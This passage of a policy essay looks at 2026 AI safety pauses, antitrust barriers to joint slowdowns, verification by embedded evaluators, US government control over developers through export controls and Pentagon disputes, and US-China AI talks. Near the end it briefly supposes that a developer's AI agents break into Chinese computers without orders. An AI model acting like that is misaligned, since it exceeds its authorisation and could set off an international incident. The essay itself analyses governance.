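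A pending share sale could make a developer more or less careful about safety, because the company wants to avoid a scandal but also wants new products and fast growth. Anthropic first disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed the training run by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei cited the delay as an example of responsible conduct only after the company went public. Tech Trenches accepts the prospectus as evidence that the delay happened, but sees a pattern of safety warnings coming close to product launches and fundraising.

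The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the essay, but it is hard to tell from this whether investors minded the delay, because funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom to accept a delay than most directors do, because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects.

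Better security has a commercial benefit too. A rival that stole Anthropic's weights would get a copy of the model itself, which is worth much more than what it could learn through distillation. Amodei may have wanted to protect the public from a stolen model, to protect his company's lead, or both. A developer that is short of chips can also lose less by pausing a training run, because it can use the freed chips to serve paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power. I know of no evidence that OpenAI paused to free chips, but if it used them to serve customers, it lost less than the missed research time alone would indicate.

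Expected regulation explains what the companies announced better than it explains what they stopped. According to Herbst, Axios reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers did not think Congress could then pass AI rules, but wanted to influence the rules it might adopt after a catastrophe. Amodei openly described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards the law he wanted. Six weeks before the November essay, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had been promoting a narrower bill, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The judge could halt it only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

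Concern about safety is the most convincing explanation for decisions made before an outsider was hurt, such as OpenAI's holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. KTVU says OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Even then, the company may have been worried about bad publicity if the model misbehaved after release. The motives are hard to separate because the incidents seem to have both changed what executives believed about the danger and raised the legal and political risks of ignoring it. But OpenAI did hold the model back, so competition does not always override safety.

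### Whether rivals followed or took advantage

Anthropic's oldest example of restraint is its delay of the first version of Claude, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that the company held Claude back for roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. Anthropic arguably gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, and the race began anyway. Altman had hurried ChatGPT because he heard that Anthropic was working on its own chatbot.

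Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos in 2026. During those months, in April, OpenAI released a stronger public model. Anthropic benefited when OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and in late October thezvi considered it clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI released its next ones. Opus 5.5 must have been nearly finished before OpenAI's September pause, so the pause didn't cause its success, but it did remove a competing model.

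Google's releases are the clearest sign that not everyone slowed down. Between mid-October and 18 November it released four Gemini 4 models, and it says the last, Neon, ranks first on a coding index. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which collects hostile reactions to Amodei's essay, contrasts these releases with Anthropic's delay. Meta says it delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down.

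Progress at the frontier hasn't visibly slowed either, despite the pauses. The best score on Epoch's index rose faster between June and mid-November than before. A delay in training takes months to affect the models on sale, so a slowdown could still appear in 2027.

Rivals were quicker to match a less demanding measure. On 12 September Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, and the September White House accord recommended similar steps across the industry. This supports what Amodei calls the "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Zvi likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job.

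Competitors may copy a developer's use of an evaluator without ever copying a pause, because an evaluator takes only some staff time and some loss of secrecy, while a pause can lose the developer its lead. According to thezvi, Anthropic treats slowing the frontier as something the whole industry must do together, and says in the prospectus that it could lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. *The Capitalist's Conscience*, by saanyaojha, describes a similar position in June, when Anthropic wanted any slowdown to be verifiable and coordinated among laboratories and countries. The delay announced in November went further than that position, but only by weeks.

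### What stands in the way of an agreement

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists such agreements among the legal dangers of cooperating on safety, along with price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging sensitive commercial information. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, since each company would delay its products on condition that the others did. A company that pauses alone has made no agreement, which may be one reason developers announce delays separately and urge others to follow.

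Until 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines that recognised some benefits of collaboration between competitors. In a 2024 submission, Anthropic asked for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead argues that even a mistaken fear of prosecution can discourage companies from cooperating. He wants the government to protect specified forms of cooperation through legal safe harbours, modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

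Companies already cooperate on less sensitive matters. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that funds safety research and has an information-sharing agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. An agreement to pause when a model fails a safety test would require much more trust, since a company that ignored it could get months ahead of the others.

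An agreement to slow down raises a real antitrust concern because it could protect the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, accuses Amodei of wanting rules that suit laboratories with large legal teams. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about cost. A company that has just raised $81 billion from a share sale can afford government tests and a 90-day wait more easily than a developer still trying to reach the frontier. A safe harbour that covered safety tests and incident reports but excluded prices and customers would reduce this risk, though a coordinated pause would still limit output.

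Even a legal agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, and outsiders may not know when the run begins. The 14-day wait would be even harder to check. An inspector would need to know when Anthropic finished training the model, which jobs used it afterwards, and whether each job was really safety research. A study of how to supervise a model might also produce methods that make the next model more capable.

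Embedded evaluators could examine some of those records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably explained around 80 percent of the increase. An agreement would need this kind of information, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

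Zvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. A developer might reasonably worry that an evaluator who sees its training methods will later work for a competitor. Evaluators could promise secrecy and report only whether a company had kept to the agreement, but its rivals would have to trust the verdict without seeing the evidence. They might find that especially hard if the evaluator said a company pulling ahead of them was following the rules.

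## Whether developers or governments hold the control

Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis each run a company that has to obey the law, and in June 2026 the American government stopped one of those companies from selling its best models. A government could therefore restrict whoever won a contest between these men, though people who describe such a contest tend to assume that the winner would be free to use what he had won. An agreement among developers to slow down would also need someone to enforce it, and governments are the obvious candidates.

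Whether governments are stronger than developers depends on the kind of power. Governments have nearly all the formal power, which is the legal authority to make laws, grant licences, set export rules and decide what the state buys. Developers have much of the practical power, which comes from being needed. For example, officials may rely on a developer's engineers to judge a model, or a ministry may be unable to work without the developer's data centres. Developers also spend heavily on political power, which is influence over the people who hold formal power, through campaign money or access to the president.

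### The order that switched off Fable

On 12 June the Commerce Department notified Anthropic that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would fall under the Export Administration Regulations, according to *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026). These rules cover goods, software and technology that leave the United States. Anthropic disabled both models rather than only blocking customers abroad, perhaps because giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States.

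CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Congress has never passed a law requiring approval for a new model, but the export controls in effect imposed that requirement for 18 days.

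The department never explained the controls, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). A company that doesn't know what officials objected to will have trouble fixing it. It will also have trouble challenging the controls in court, because American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Such a request is hard to refuse if a company thinks an order might follow.

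Both cases are better evidence of power over releases than over research. CNA describes a suspension of access but not of training, and a developer cut off from its customers for three weeks could still use the same models to build the next ones. Officials could slow that work too by applying the export rules to a developer's foreign researchers. But they would need to know what the company was doing internally, and Lutnick's description suggests that they relied on Anthropic's help even to judge a finished product.

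### The Pentagon's quarrel over limits on use

Anthropic had already been in a dispute with the Department of Defense, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the department said it would treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Zafar notes that the June restrictions came after the label, but they came more than three months later, and the order of events doesn't show that the label caused them.

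The label went further than a customer's decision to stop buying, because it also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

Trump allowed six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that the military had some difficulty doing without it. But it also had another supplier in OpenAI, which signed its own agreement and said that the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. If so, the dispute may have been as much about who sets the limits as about what they are.

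If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, the department would have had a harder choice, either to accept the company's terms or to try to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production. Officials had threatened to use that law. Competition between developers therefore gives a government more power over each of them.

### A voluntary accord and a task force

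After the summer's incidents, the Trump administration mostly asked companies to restrain themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Under the accord, the companies would in effect police themselves, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

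A signatory that broke its commitments might still face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead their customers, so a developer that advertised its compliance and then dismissed its auditor would be taking a risk. But the penalty would be for the false claim, and a developer could avoid it by promising less.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* also lists Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The members report to Trump and his chief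 of staff. They have 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role, which makes their report due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

The Force is a coordinating committee rather than a regulator. Its charter calls for it to address AI threats while preventing overregulation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But its members run agencies that can sue developers, buy from them or investigate their foreign customers. If the Force got those agencies to act together, it could put far more pressure on a company than the accord does.

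Clayton seems unlikely to use that pressure to slow anyone down. He has rejected a pause, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. He also compares AI to aviation, saying the United States promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The comparison suggests a stricter policy than his own, because the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, while liability law mostly applies after a crash.

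### A regulator that the leaders would build themselves

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, and now reportedly plan their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

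Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, so an expelled broker loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that Clayton chaired from 2017 to 2020, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

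Without Congress, the three developers can copy FINRA's inspections but not its power to expel a firm from the industry. If the Standards Authority found that a member had released a dangerous model, the member could resign and keep selling it. Voluntary membership might still matter if large customers or the Pentagon refused to buy from non-members, or if insurers refused to cover them. Without that pressure, the developers most in need of supervision could avoid it by leaving.

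Critics fear that the proposed standards body would have too much power over the wrong companies. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, likened the plan to a cartel. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He and Jensen Huang argue that rules for frontier AI protect the companies already in front. On this view, the leaders would design the tests around their own methods, and newcomers would have to pass their competitors' tests before they could compete. Huang, who has since resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, directed his September criticism at warnings of doom, not at the body itself.

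The backers' best answer is that they asked for government oversight first, which companies that wanted to write their own rules would be unlikely to do. They could also limit the rules to models above a certain capability, so that most start-ups would never deal with the Standards Authority. But that wouldn't help Meta, which is trying to reach the frontier. Whether the Authority protects the leading companies will depend mainly on who appoints its board and whether a public agency can overrule it.

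Zuckerberg's advice to Trump is also an example of political power. Although Meta can't veto a federal law, its head can talk to the president, whose support such a law would need.

### The stage and the show in China

Chinese officials describe their approach to AI with a slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state designs what companies build on, from power stations to the supply of graduates, and then invites several companies to compete. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) calls the first practice "infrastructural statecraft" and the second "managed pluralism".

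The Chinese state influences where data centres are built and which chips they use. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, which began in 2022, put clusters of data centres in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. The state also guarantees a market for Chinese chips through procurement mandates and tax breaks, and by informally telling state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia. Provincial and city governments add their own incentives, so companies can sometimes use one part of the state as leverage against another.

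The state also has more direct means of control. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. The state can also take a small stake with unusual rights. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Regulators can also intervene, as in November 2020, when they stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

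Companies keep considerable freedom within these limits. They set their own prices, choose their own research and have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish their models. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer could use a very powerful model for its own research without registering it.

Nvidia's H200 chip is a test of managed pluralism. If Yu is right, companies should choose what to build while the state decides which chips they use. Chinese developers were short of chips in 2026, yet Beijing limited imports of the H200. In November, Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for it while China tried to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent has a reason to present his government's chip policy as firm.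 Companies free to choose would probably have ordered more H200s, although price and American licence terms may have discouraged some of them.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres outside China, but the US government moved to close this route. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Managed pluralism therefore fits the chips that Chinese companies import, but not the computing power they rent abroad, which a foreign government can take away.

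The Chinese state has more formal power over its developers than the American state. Anthropic sued the American government and won a temporary order against it, which a Chinese developer could hardly expect to do against the Chinese government. The difference in practical power is smaller. When Mythos alarmed Chinese officials, they pressed companies to match it, presumably because the companies employed the people capable of building such a model.

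### What the talks with China have produced

A government that can overrule its own developers still has to deal with the other government. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The table relies on The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

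| Result | How it became public | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Whether it can decide anything |
| A channel for warnings about AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Who staffs it, what counts as serious and what follows a warning |
| An exchange of methods for testing models before release | Speech by Bessent, November | What each country would share |
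| Human involvement in military decisions | Television interview with Bessent, November | Which decisions it covers and how anyone would check |

If an American developer's agents broke into Chinese computers without orders, Washington could use the warning channel to tell Beijing that it was an accident before anyone treated it as an attack. But a government can warn only about incidents it knows of, so the channel depends on developers noticing what their models do and reporting it promptly. Beijing would also have to believe the warning.

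The military understanding is harder to interpret because Bessent described it in two ways. He said the leaders agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human being. Only the first version would clearly cover a single drone choosing a target. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. By comparison, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the commitment the same day.

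Human involvement can also be a formality, as when an officer has ten seconds to approve a strike and the AI has already made most of the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if nobody defines which decisions humans must make.

None of these results limits what either country's developers may build. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The Chinese account of that meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option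 to contain chip row*.

The new chip rule took effect on the day they met, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The two governments had therefore begun to cooperate on accidents while competing harder over compute, the resource that most determines who leads. Further talks were possible at December's G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

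### Which contests a government could end

A government could end a dispute over who may use a commercial model, at least while the developer still holds the weights. The June order took effect almost immediately. A similar order would not work on an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. A government could punish companies that host the model, but companies abroad might ignore it.

Washington or Beijing could probably also end the race among its own developers by requiring a licence for large training runs, forcing the companies to merge, or taking them over. In the United States this would almost certainly need Congress to act, and a few members already want something similar. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Officials would also need enough expertise to tell whether a secret project was continuing,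 and many of the people who have it work for the companies they would be inspecting.

A government's chance to act against a developer may not last. A developer whose models run the army's logistics and the tax system could make a shutdown very disruptive without breaking any law. A government with several suppliers and its own engineers would find it easier to shut down one supplier.

Neither government can end the contest between the two countries by itself. The United States can slow Chinese development and make it more expensive by withholding chips, but China has its own factories, engineers and published methods. If Washington stopped every American developer, Chinese ones could continue. Ending the contest would take an agreement that each side could verify, and the two sides have not begun to negotiate one in the 2026 talks.

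A government also can't be trusted to settle a contest over its own power. If Congress merged the leading developers into a national laboratory, Altman and Amodei would lose much of their control, but a president, a general or the laboratory's director would gain it. The Pentagon dispute was a small contest of this kind, in which the company wanted limits on surveillance and weapons and the government wanted to decide for itself. Courts, legislators and voters can restrain a government as long as its officials and soldiers still obey the law and AI hasn't replaced too many of them.
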